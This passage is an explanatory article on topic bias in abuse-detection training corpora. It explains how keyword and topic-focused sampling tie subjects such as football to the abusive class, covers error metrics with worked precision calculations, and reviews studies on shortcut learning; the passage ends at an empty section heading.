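# Topic bias in training data for online abuse detection: why classifiers mistake harmless text for abuse

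## What an abuse classifier learns from and how its errors are counted

Topic bias is a fault in the data from which abuse classifiers learn to sort online posts into abusive and benign ones. A post is benign if people have labelled it as not abusive, or would be right to. The classifier learns the difference from examples that people have already labelled. If many of the abusive examples concern football and few of the benign ones do, the word "football" is useful evidence of abuse within that collection, and the classifier may go on to flag harmless posts about last night's match. If nearly all the benign examples concern one subject, the classifier can also flag harmless posts about anything else.

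### From posts to flags

Most researchers treat abuse detection as supervised classification, according to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020). In this method, a program receives texts with the right answers attached and fits a rule that reproduces those answers. A well-documented example is the classifier that Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (*Ex Machina*, 2016) built for the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google unit, to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia.

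The researchers sampled 115,737 comments from about 63 million that people had left on English Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. At least ten paid crowd workers read each comment and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment, and the majority answer became the label. The workers agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.45, in line with other crowdsourced studies of this kind.

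The simpler of their models, a logistic regression, breaks a comment into words or short runs of characters and gives each piece a weight. It adds up the weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the human labels as closely as possible. The model uses only the text of the comment, not information about its writer or the surrounding discussion. No step in this procedure separates insults from subject matter, so any piece of text that appears more often in attacks than elsewhere can get a weight that counts towards "attack". Many later studies replace the logistic regression with BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text, but they too fit it to the labels.

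The last step is to set a threshold score above which a comment counts as an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues set theirs at 0.425. They tested the classifier on a part of the labelled sample that they had kept back. This test is in-domain, because the test comments come from the same corpus (the labelled collection) as the training comments. An out-of-domain test uses text from another source, and a cross-dataset test uses one labelled corpus for training and another for testing.

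### Explicit and implicit abuse

Classifiers learn explicit abuse much more easily than implicit abuse. Explicit abuse uses abusive words, as when one Wikipedia editor tells another to stop editing and adds an insult. Implicit abuse works by stereotype, irony or insinuation, without such words. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) gives the example "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman".

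To see how much of each kind a corpus holds, they counted the abusive posts that contain at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. The count is a lower bound on explicit abuse because any lexicon has gaps. After reading a sample, they were fairly confident that the gaps did not much change the ranking of the corpora. The distinction matters for topic bias because a classifier that finds no insult in a post has little to go on except the post's topic.

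### Three corpora

Three labelled English datasets recur throughout this literature. The counts below come from Wiegand and colleagues, who merged each dataset's abusive labels into one class to make the figures comparable.

| Corpus | Source | Abusive labels | Benign label | Posts | Abusive | Abusive posts containing an abusive word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Kaggle version) | Wikipedia discussion pages | Toxic | Normal or Non-toxic | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% |
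| Founta | Twitter | Abusive, Hateful | Normal | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% |
| Waseem | Twitter | Sexist, Racist | Neither | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% |

The Wikipedia corpus exists in several releases of different sizes. The 115,737 comments of the original study are labelled for personal attacks, and 11.7% of them are attacks. A later release is labelled for toxicity, a broader notion that covers any rude, hateful or unreasonable comment likely to make a person leave the conversation. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) used this release in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* and counted 15,362 Toxic and 144,324 Normal comments, just under 160,000 in all. A third release was used in a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes a copy with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments.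 This copy leaves out the test comments that did not count towards contestants' scores. The figure of 312,737 is about 89,000 higher than its total, most likely because it includes the unscored comments.

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, collected tweets over eleven days in the spring of 2017 and had five crowd workers judge each of 80,000. They started with seven labels, but in trial rounds the workers could not tell "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" apart, so these became one class, Abusive, for strongly impolite or hurtful language. Hateful remained a separate class, for hatred or insults aimed at people because of attributes such as race, religion or gender. Of the final judgments, 11% were Abusive, 7.5% Hateful, 59% Normal and 22.5% Spam, a class that later studies of abuse usually drop. This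 corpus too has changed size. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko count 27,150 Abusive, 4,965 Hateful and 53,851 Normal tweets. Abusive and Hateful tweets together therefore make up 37% of the tweets outside the Spam class, against the 14.1% in the table. Founta and colleagues had announced that they would add more tweets chosen for likely abuse, which may explain the rise.

The Waseem corpus is the smallest and oldest of the three. For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) labelled 16,914 tweets themselves using eleven criteria. They marked 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Tweets in the "neither" class can still be abusive in other ways, so Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko left that class out of their own tests.

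### Topic bias and the faults that resemble it

Topic bias is a skew in the subjects of a training corpus, in one class or both, that lets a classifier use subject as a sign of abuse. It is one kind of selection bias, which is any mismatch between the training sample and the text on which people later use the classifier. In the Waseem corpus, Wiegand and colleagues found that words such as "announcer", "commentator" and "football" occur almost exclusively in abusive tweets, because so many of the sexist tweets concern women in sports broadcasting. Several other faults can also make a classifier do well on text from its own corpus and badly on other text, and they need different fixes.

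Task formulation bias is a mismatch between the definitions of abuse behind two corpora. The Waseem criteria cover any tweet that negatively stereotypes a minority, however politely. The Wikipedia workers judged whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. A courteous tweet claiming that women cannot understand football could be labelled Sexist under the first definition and Normal under the second, so a classifier trained on the Wikipedia corpus would be marked wrong on some Waseem tweets even if its training data covered every subject evenly. Such differences are common. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) compared the guidelines of four widely used Twitter corpora and concluded that they describe different tasks.

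Class imbalance is a difference in the number of examples in each class, regardless of their topics. The toxicity release of the Wikipedia corpus has more than nine Normal comments for every Toxic one, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 90% of the time. Training on such data tends to push a classifier towards the larger class. Changing the proportions corrects the imbalance but not topic bias, because a corpus with equal classes can still have all its comments about football in one class.

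Annotator bias comes from the people who label the data. Waseem and Hovy asked an outside reviewer, a gender studies student, to check their labels, and 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. For example, they had marked a tweet as sexist for calling some contestants on the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules* "just horrible", but the reviewer saw nothing sexist in it. The classifier learns whichever label goes into the corpus. Other corpora also contain disputed labels. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a re-examination that questioned 10–15% of the labels in the Kaggle version of the Wikipedia corpus and in another Twitter collection.

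Author bias is the bias most closely related to topic bias, and the two often occur together. It arises when a few people wrote most of the examples in one class. In the copy of the Waseem corpus that Wiegand and colleagues examined, a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets. A classifier can do well on that data by learning the account's phrasing or its favourite subjects. If it learns the subjects, the author bias is also a topic bias.

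### Counting the errors

A classifier can miss abusive posts or flag benign ones. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of abusive posts that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign posts that it flags. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, the share of benign posts that it does not flag, which is one minus the false positive rate.

Both errors hurt people. A false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention Black activists who reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism, and small businesses that lost revenue in 2020 when automatic moderation took down innocuous advertisements. A false negative leaves abuse online, and its targets may withdraw. In a Wikimedia Foundation survey cited by Wulczyn and colleagues, 54% of those who had experienced harassment said they participated less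 in the project where it happened. Raising a given classifier's threshold spares more harmless posts but misses more abuse, and lowering it does the opposite.

Neither rate answers the question a moderator is likely to ask, which is how many of the flagged posts really are abusive. That share is the precision, and it depends on how common abuse is. Let p be the prevalence of abuse, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Out of all posts, a share pT are abusive and flagged, and a share (1 − p)F are benign and flagged. So

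precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

In a set of 10,000 posts with a prevalence of 1%, 100 posts are abusive and 9,900 are benign. A classifier that catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 5% of benign posts would flag 90 of the abusive posts and 495 of the benign ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags would be right, a precision of about 15%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would still leave 99 false flags against 90 true ones. On a test set in which half the posts are abusive, the original classifier, with its 5% false positive rate, would reach a precision of about 95%, because there would be far fewer benign posts for each abusive one.

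A prevalence of 1% is realistic. Founta and colleagues put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the label, and 0.9% of comments in the random part of the Wikipedia sample were attacks. The formula can be checked against the Wikipedia classifier, which had a true positive rate of 0.63 and a false positive rate of 0.0034 at its chosen threshold. With a prevalence of 0.9%, the formula gives a precision of 0.63, which is what Wulczyn and colleagues reported. So more than a third of the classifier's flags were wrong, even though it wrongly flagged only about one benign comment in 300. If a modest topic bias raised the false positive rate to one in 100 on unfamiliar subjects, with everything else the same, precision would drop to 36%, and most flags would be wrong.

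Research papers usually summarize these errors in one number, the macro-averaged F1. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). The macro average gives equal weight to the F1 scores of the abusive and benign classes, so a program that never flags anything cannot score well just because most posts are benign. But the macro-averaged F1 can stay almost the same when the mix of errors changes. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained one classifier on the full Wikipedia corpus and another on a version with equal numbers of abusive and benign comments, then tested both on the same tweets. The second caught more of the abuse and wrongly flagged more of the benign tweets, yet their macro-averaged F1 scores were 0.899 and 0.896.

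## How the way posts are collected skews their subjects

Almost nobody trains an abuse classifier on a random sample of posts, because hardly any of the posts would be abusive. Founta and colleagues put the share of abusive tweets at 0.1% to 3%. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 5,000 hateful tweets would have to label about 1.7 million. For *HateDay*, an earlier dataset from the same day, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three people label the same 20,000 random tweets from Kenya and found 31 hateful ones.

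Researchers raise the share of abusive posts in their sample before labelling starts. Their method largely determines which subjects end up in the abusive class and which in the benign one.

### Boosted random sampling

In boosted random sampling, researchers start with a random sample and add posts that are likely to be abusive. Wulczyn and colleagues added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, which raised the share of attacks from 0.9% to 11.7%. Founta and colleagues started with random tweets and added others found using controversial hashtags and a large dictionary of slurs, according to Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets* (2020).

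The random part gives the benign class a rough cross-section of what people on the platform discuss. The added part brings in the subjects that blocked users were arguing about. Those subjects can enter both classes, because blocked users also write harmless comments, often in the same arguments. Some skew remains. A few quarrelsome people may write much of the abuse, and a dictionary of slurs finds explicit abuse more readily than implicit abuse. The subjects also still come from a single platform, and people on Wikipedia's discussion pages mostly discuss Wikipedia.

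### Topic-focused sampling

In topic-focused sampling, researchers choose search words, pages or subjects that they expect to attract abuse and label the posts they find, without including a random sample. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms, including a hashtag for the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules* and phrases such as "race card". Kumar and colleagues picked Facebook pages on subjects that tend to draw abuse.

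This method narrows the range of subjects in both classes, and it can also tie a subject to one class. Suppose people write 10,000 posts about football in a month, and 100 of them are sexist. A researcher searches for a hashtag popular with people who object to female commentators, and finds 80 of the sexist posts and 20 harmless ones. Sexist posts then make up 80% of the football posts in the corpus, compared with 1% on the platform. The labellers never see the other 9,880 harmless posts. Even if every label is correct, the word "football" will be strong evidence of abuse within the corpus.

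The search terms used to collect posts can predict whether those posts are labeled abusive. In the Waseem corpus, Wiegand and colleagues found that the query "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with benign ones.

In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of keyword sampling directly by drawing keyword samples and random samples from the same pool of YouTube comments, which came from popular channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the keyword samples, 66% of comments referred to gender, compared with 24% to 35% in the random samples, depending on the country.

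The keywords also made the sampled comments about gender more negative. Of the random comments about gender on which labellers agreed, 18% were negative, a class that includes stereotypes and objectifying remarks as well as outright abuse. The published counts imply a figure of about 58% for the rest of the dataset, most of which came from keyword searches. A classifier trained on those comments would learn to treat gender as a much stronger sign of hostility than it is on YouTube. The keyword lists included pronouns and supportive phrases, so a list made only of abusive terms would probably skew the sample further. Part of the skew arose because Koch and colleagues took up to 20 comments for each keyword, which gave a rare insult as much weight as a common pronoun.

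### Keyword lists

Keyword searches are the usual way to build these datasets. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. Of these, 73 used keywords or hashtags, 26 drew on pages or communities where abuse was likely, and 25 drew on posts by particular users. Some combined several methods.

*Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), a report on a shared task in hate speech detection, warns that hand-made keyword lists may limit a collection to the topics and words that people remember. Choosing posts with a classifier instead does not necessarily help. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that a classifier trained on older corpora can pass their topical bias into the new one.

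Searching for posts by keyword shapes the benign class as much as the abusive one. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted slurs and swear words in several Twitter corpora. One was the Davidson corpus, whose creators had searched for terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech. In that corpus, 3,992 of the 4,163 benign tweets (96%) contain a slur or swear word. In the Founta corpus, 5,517 of the 67,881 benign tweets (8%) do, counting spam as benign. The Davidson figure is high partly because Yin and Zubiaga also took their list of slurs from Hatebase. Even so, only 171 benign tweets in that corpus contain no word on the lists, so a classifier trained on it gets almost no examples of ordinary conversation.

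New corpora still use keywords to find posts, often because there is no alternative. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection in African languages, draws on keyword lists, crowdsourced keywords and existing lexicons. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based violence in Arabic, African French and Swahili, first used tiplines where people could report posts. Reports came in unevenly across the regions, so it added posts from X found by keyword.

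### Authors, months and platforms

A few prolific people can skew a class. In the Waseem corpus, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets. One account wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets, or 99%, and the next most prolific wrote eight. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021) found in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* that the words most typical of the racist class, and therefore of that account, concern Islam.

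They did not find the same concentration in three other English corpora or in three Arabic ones. For most of these, however, they could count only tweets that were still online. Between 37% and 58% of the tweets in the English corpora had disappeared, and abusive tweets had disappeared more often. If Twitter had suspended the most prolific abusers, their tweets would be missing from the count, so the Waseem corpus may be less exceptional than it looks.

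The dates of collection affect a corpus's subjects because people argue about the news. Wich and colleagues examined a corpus that Vidgen and colleagues had collected during the COVID-19 pandemic to study prejudice against East Asians. The words most typical of its hostile class include "china", "virus" and "wuhan", and almost none are insults. Ousidhoum and colleagues examined a German corpus of 469 tweets collected using ten keywords about the refugee crisis. Its topic words included the name of Angela Merkel, then chancellor. A classifier trained on either corpus learns from posts about one public argument in one period.

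Abuse datasets also rely heavily on a single site, Twitter (now X). In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 70 of the 135 datasets use it, compared with 15 for Facebook, 11 for YouTube and three for Wikipedia comments. The concentration is stronger in some languages. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) lists 12 Arabic hate speech corpora, 11 of which use only Twitter. It also lists 29 English corpora, and Wang and colleagues saw no decline in the dominance of English over the years.

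### Six corpora compared

Wiegand and colleagues examined whether a classifier's results reflect the sampling method. They trained and tested the same program, FastText, on each of six corpora separately. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the program trains on nine-tenths of a corpus, is tested on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has served as the test set. The scores below are macro-averaged F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

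| Corpus | Source | Sampling | Abusive posts | Abusive posts containing an abusive word | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Kaggle version) | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Several | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Several | Topic-focused | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | Topic-focused | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
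| Kumar | Facebook | Topic-focused | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Excluding the Waseem corpus, the score falls steadily as explicit abuse becomes rarer, as one would expect if implicit abuse is harder to detect. The Waseem corpus scored nine points above the value of about 71 that a straight line between the Warner and Kumar results gives for its share of explicit abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues suspected that the classifier was recognising subjects. From the 100 words most strongly associated with the abusive tweets, they picked 25 that they judged unrelated to abuse, such as "announcer" and "sport". Deleting these words and retraining the classifier lowered the score to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search words instead lowered it to 76.3. The 25 words are about 0.2% of the vocabulary, yet removing them closed more than half of the gap.

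Deleting any 25 strongly predictive words would lower a classifier's score, and the experiment did not test the effect of deleting, say, 25 insults instead. But the deleted words should not have helped the classifier detect abuse, and its false alarms on ordinary football tweets also point to topic bias. A high in-domain score can therefore be a symptom of topic bias, because the test posts have the same skew as the training posts.

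The table is weaker evidence about sampling methods in general, because the three corpora with boosted random sampling also differ from the other three in platform, size and labelling rules. Any of these could affect the scores.

### Both methods on the same posts

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to remove the difference in source by applying both methods to the same corpora. They used the Kaggle version of the Wikipedia corpus and 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. They imitated boosted random sampling by drawing posts at random from each corpus. This was sound for the Wikipedia corpus because its makers had already boosted it, but Razo and Kübler had to assume that the Civil Comments collection was similar. They imitated topic-focused sampling by drawing posts containing words such as "immigration",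 "muslim" and "feminism". On Civil Comments they also tried a single search word, "Trump". They took three samples of 20,000 posts for each condition, trained a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) on words and short phrases, and averaged the results.

| Corpus | Sample | Abusive posts | F1, abusive class | F1, benign class | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 97.1 | 81.4 |
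| Wikipedia | Many topics | 6.2% | 52.0 | 97.7 | 74.8 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 96.2 | 64.9 |
| Civil Comments | Many topics | 9.3% | 28.9 | 95.6 | 62.2 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" only | 13.6% | 38.9 | 93.7 | 66.3 |

Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method, and their results support this for these two corpora. Changing from random to topic sampling lowered performance on the abusive class by 13.6 points on Wikipedia and 4.9 on Civil Comments. Changing from Wikipedia to Civil Comments lowered it by 31.9 points with random samples and 23.1 with topic samples.

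Razo and Kübler understate the effect of sampling, though. They put the difference between the two sampling methods at about 1% and compare it with the gap of around 18 points between the Kaggle and Kumar corpora in the study by Wiegand and colleagues. A difference of about one point appears only in the benign class. The 18-point gap is in macro-averaged F1, and on that measure the sampling method made a difference of 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on Civil Comments. Part of the gap between sources may also come from different definitions of abuse, since the two corpora had different labelling schemes and Razo and Kübler counted a Civil Comments post as abusive if its toxicity score was at least 0.5.

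The choice of topic also mattered. Classifiers trained on the "Trump" samples had an F1 ten points higher on the abusive class than those trained on samples with many topics. This difference was larger than the one between random and topic sampling on the same corpus. The "Trump" samples also contained more abusive posts, which may explain some of the gain. The paper's conclusion that a narrower topic lowers F1 holds only for the benign class.

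Razo and Kübler also question the link between topic-focused sampling and implicit abuse. Using a list of 151 vetted abusive words, they found that explicit abuse was about equally common in the random and topic-focused Wikipedia samples (64% and 65%), but more common in the topic-focused sample of Civil Comments (39%, against 32% in the random one). The longer lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues had used matched 77% of the benign posts in the random Wikipedia sample, so it can overcount explicit abuse as well as miss some of it.

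In-domain F1 alone can't show how skewed a corpus is in either study, because topic sampling can raise or lower that score. A subject found mostly in the abusive class raises the score by giving the classifier a clue. If every post in both classes is about immigration, the subject gives no clue and the classifier has to detect the abuse itself. The second case may partly explain why the samples with many topics scored lower.

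### Measuring skew without labels

Ousidhoum and colleagues looked for a way to find selection bias before anyone labels a post. They used a topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, to group words that tend to occur together into lists called topics, and ran it on eleven corpora in seven languages. They then measured how close the words in these topics are in meaning to the keywords that researchers use to search for hate speech. Their measure was the cosine similarity between word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning.

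For a topic t with n words w, and a list of m keywords k, they calculate two scores:

S1(t) = (1 / nm) × the sum of sim(w, k) over all pairs of a topic word and a keyword

S2(t) = the largest sim(w, k) among those pairs

B1 and B2 are the averages of S1 and S2 over all topics. Suppose a topic consists of "refugees", "train" and "weather", and their similarities to the only keyword, "refugees", are 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Then S1, the mean, is about 0.43 and S2, the maximum, is 1. B1 measures how close the whole corpus is to the keywords, while B2 rises whenever a topic contains even one of them.

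The three English corpora, which include Waseem and Founta, got similar scores even though their makers had searched for different things. Immigrants and refugees were recurring topics in the European-language corpora, while the Arabic and Indonesian ones centred on other religious and social disputes. Several of the corpora were meant to cover those targets, so the focus on them is sometimes deliberate.

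The scores are hard to interpret on their own. B1 for the French corpus was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred. For the English corpora, B1 rose to between 0.79 and 0.96 with embeddings trained on hate speech corpora. Without a score for random tweets, there is no way to tell whether a score is too high. The measures also ignore labels, so they cannot distinguish a corpus that mentions refugees only in abusive posts, which has a topic bias, from one that mentions them equally in both classes, which may not. B1 and B2 are better suited to comparing successive rounds of a search, one of the uses Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest.

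### Comparing corpora with a random day

A random sample gives the reference point those measures lack. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that hate speech datasets cover with the groups attacked on Twitter on one day, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. In two-thirds of these twelve settings, hatred over politics was much more common on Twitter than in the datasets. Hatred over religion was often less common on Twitter than in the datasets. Coverage can also be uneven within a dataset. In HateXplain, a widely used human-labelled corpus, three target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances and the ten rarest for 2.7%, according to *PersonaHate* (2026).

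Tonneau and colleagues checked whether the mismatch was associated with worse detection. The best available classifier for a language or country did better when the datasets matched the real targets more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled posts had no significant correlation with performance. These correlations are rough because they cover only twelve languages and countries, one of which had only 31 hateful tweets. The targets of hatred are also not quite the same as the subjects of posts, and the comparison covers only hateful posts, so it cannot show which harmless subjects are missing from the posts labelled harmless.

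## How a classifier comes to treat a subject as a sign of abuse

A skewed corpus can cause false alarms in two ways. If a subject occurs mostly in the abusive examples, like football in the Waseem corpus, the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of abuse. If the benign examples cover only a few subjects, the classifier learns to treat their vocabulary as a sign of harmlessness, and a harmless post that lacks it can look abusive even if the post's subject appears nowhere in the training data. A list of the words most typical of abusive posts will show a subject like football, but not the subjects missing from the benign posts.

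### Subjects that occur mostly in abusive posts

Wiegand and colleagues made such lists by ranking words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word occurs in abusive posts with how often it would occur there by chance. In the Founta corpus, the top ten are all slurs, insults or swear words. In the Waseem corpus, most are ordinary words such as "comedian" and "driver". Two of the most predictive words in the Warner corpus are "CBS" and "Hollywood", because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In the Kumar corpus of Facebook posts, even common Arabic names such as Nahid correlate strongly with abuse.

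Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a topic t should change the odds of abuse within a corpus:

P(abusive | t) / P(benign | t) = [P(abusive) / P(benign)] × [P(t | abusive) / P(t | benign)]

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on the sizes of the two classes. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the topic is in abusive posts than in benign ones. The topic raises the odds of abuse if this ratio is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1.

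Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko fitted a topic model with 20 topics to the toxicity release of the Wikipedia corpus and sorted the topics into three groups by reading their most probable words. Two topics are general, with words such as "think", "time" and "life". Seven involve profanity, personal attacks or identity groups. The other eleven are platform-specific, with words such as "page", "delete" and "article".

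| Topic group | Share of Toxic comments | Share of Normal comments | Likelihood ratio | Chance of toxicity given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 48% | 24% | 2.0 | 18% |
| Profanity, attacks and identity | 34% | 18% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Platform-specific | 18% | 58% | 0.31 | 3% |

The formula gives the last two columns. With 15,362 Toxic and 144,324 Normal comments, the prior odds are 0.106. For a general comment, the odds of toxicity are 0.106 × 48/24 = 0.213, a probability of 0.213/1.213, or about 18%. For a platform-specific comment, the odds are 0.106 × 18/58 = 0.033, a probability of about 3%.

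This calculation makes two simplifications. A topic model describes each comment as a mixture of topics, but Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko assigned each comment only its most probable one, so an insult within an argument about deleting an article counts under a single topic. The formula also uses only the topic as evidence, while a classifier uses all the words in a comment.

A chance of 18% is too low to trigger a flag at a threshold of 50%, but it can change the outcome when there is other evidence. Suppose a mildly rude word is five times as common in Toxic comments as in Normal ones, and within each class it is equally common in every topic. The word then multiplies the odds of toxicity by five. This raises the chance to 52% for a general comment and 14% for a platform-specific one, so the classifier flags only the general comment.

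Words like "think" and "life" are not hostile. General topics have a ratio of 2 largely because so many of the Normal comments are about editing Wikipedia. Platform-specific topics make up 58% of the Normal comments and 18% of the Toxic ones, which leaves 42% and 82% for all other subjects combined. The average ratio for those subjects must therefore be 82/42, or about 2, whatever they are.

### Benign posts that cover few subjects

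Suppose 90% of the benign posts in a corpus and 40% of the abusive ones contain words typical of one website, such as "edit" and "page". These words are then absent from 10% of the benign posts and 60% of the abusive ones, so their absence multiplies the odds of abuse by 6. If the classes are the same size, a post without these words has about an 86% chance of being abusive. If there are nine benign posts for every abusive one, the odds are 6 to 9 and the chance is 40%.

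In the balanced corpus, a logistic regression that used only this feature would have a constant of 1.79 (the natural logarithm of 6) and a weight of −2.60 for site vocabulary. A post about gardening on some other website has no site vocabulary, so its score is the constant alone, which converts to an 86% probability of abuse. In the corpus with nine benign posts for every abusive one, the weight is the same but the constant drops to −0.41, or 40%. Balancing the classes, a common remedy for class imbalance, would therefore push every post without site vocabulary over a 50% threshold. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found false alarms of this kind when they trained a classifier only on comments about platform-specific topics.

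Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a neural network's predictions often move towards the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier, that prediction matches the class proportions in the training data, which would be 50% abusive in the balanced toy corpus and 10% in the other. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed constants largely determine the output. The pattern held across eight datasets, only one of them text, and it had exceptions.

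A harmless post about gardening is probably not that unfamiliar, though, because it is written in everyday English. In the toy corpus, everyday English without site vocabulary occurs mostly in abusive posts. The gardening post resembles those posts, so the 86% figure is likely to be the better guide.

### Why an in-domain test rewards the shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when a cow is on a beach. Their closest parallel to topic bias is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It learned to identify the hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to predict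 pneumonia reasonably well. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. An abuse classifier takes the same shortcut if it recognises the subject of a post and applies that subject's rate of abuse in the corpus.

An in-domain test can't expose this rule, because researchers usually split the corpus at random, which keeps every likelihood ratio about the same in the training and test parts. In the balanced toy corpus, a rule that flags every post without site vocabulary catches 60% of the abuse and wrongly flags 10% of the benign posts. Its accuracy is 75%, although it doesn't use insults as a signal. On a website where nobody uses that vocabulary, the same rule flags every post, so its false positive rate is 100%.

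In-domain testing also gives researchers a reason to keep the shortcut. Deleting topic words from the Waseem corpus lowered the in-domain score, so anyone choosing between the two versions by that score would keep the words.

Random splits also hide the effect of changing news. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) studied 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, using the moderators' decisions as labels. They made two training sets of equal size, one from the first year and one from the whole period, and tested both on comments from the last eight months. Training on the whole period, as a random split does, made the classifiers look better than they would be on future comments. Classifiers trained on comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic did sharply worse on comments written during it, and most of the new words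 in the later comments concerned the pandemic.

There may be causes other than a change of subject. Moderators can change what they reject, and *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how hate speech evolves, also considers new words and new meanings of existing words.

### How neural models pick up a subject

A neural network can learn to rely on topics even when no input names them. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained one to identify a writer's native language from Reddit posts in English. The ten native languages were equally represented, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The network was right 52.5% of the time on posts from the Europe-related forums it had trained on, but only 25.7% of the time on posts from other forums.

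The words most typical of each language were mostly names of places, nationalities and politicians, such as "stockholm" for Swedish. Masking the 20 most typical words for each language in the test posts reduced in-domain accuracy to 32.8%. The network had a different task from abuse detection but was trained the same way, on texts and labels alone, and it relied heavily on subject matter.

Pre-trained models such as BERT already represent much of this information before they are fine-tuned (trained further on a labelled corpus). Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 10,000 sentences from film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They turned each sentence into a list of numbers by averaging BERT's internal representations of its words, then grouped the lists into five clusters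 without using any labels. About 88% of the sentences were in a cluster dominated by their own source. The sources also differ in style, so the clusters do not reflect topic alone.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes work by Lovering and colleagues in which two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how easy it is to extract after pre-training, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for it. Subject matter is easy to extract from BERT, and a corpus with topic bias provides evidence that certain subjects signal abuse.

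Even so, a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this by having a language model edit texts to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the classifier's scores changed. In a task about logical inference, one pattern of words multiplied the odds of a label by 10, yet neither of the two models tested relied on it. On comments labelled for toxicity, both models relied on the suspect patterns, most of which included identity words. When these comments were grouped by identity and label, BERT classified only 59.0% correctly in the worst group, compared with 92.6% overall.

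The method works only for patterns that can be written as an explicit rule, so it doesn't work for topics. Evidence that classifiers rely on whole topics has to come from other methods, such as experiments that change the topics in the training data.

### Why implicit abuse invites the shortcut

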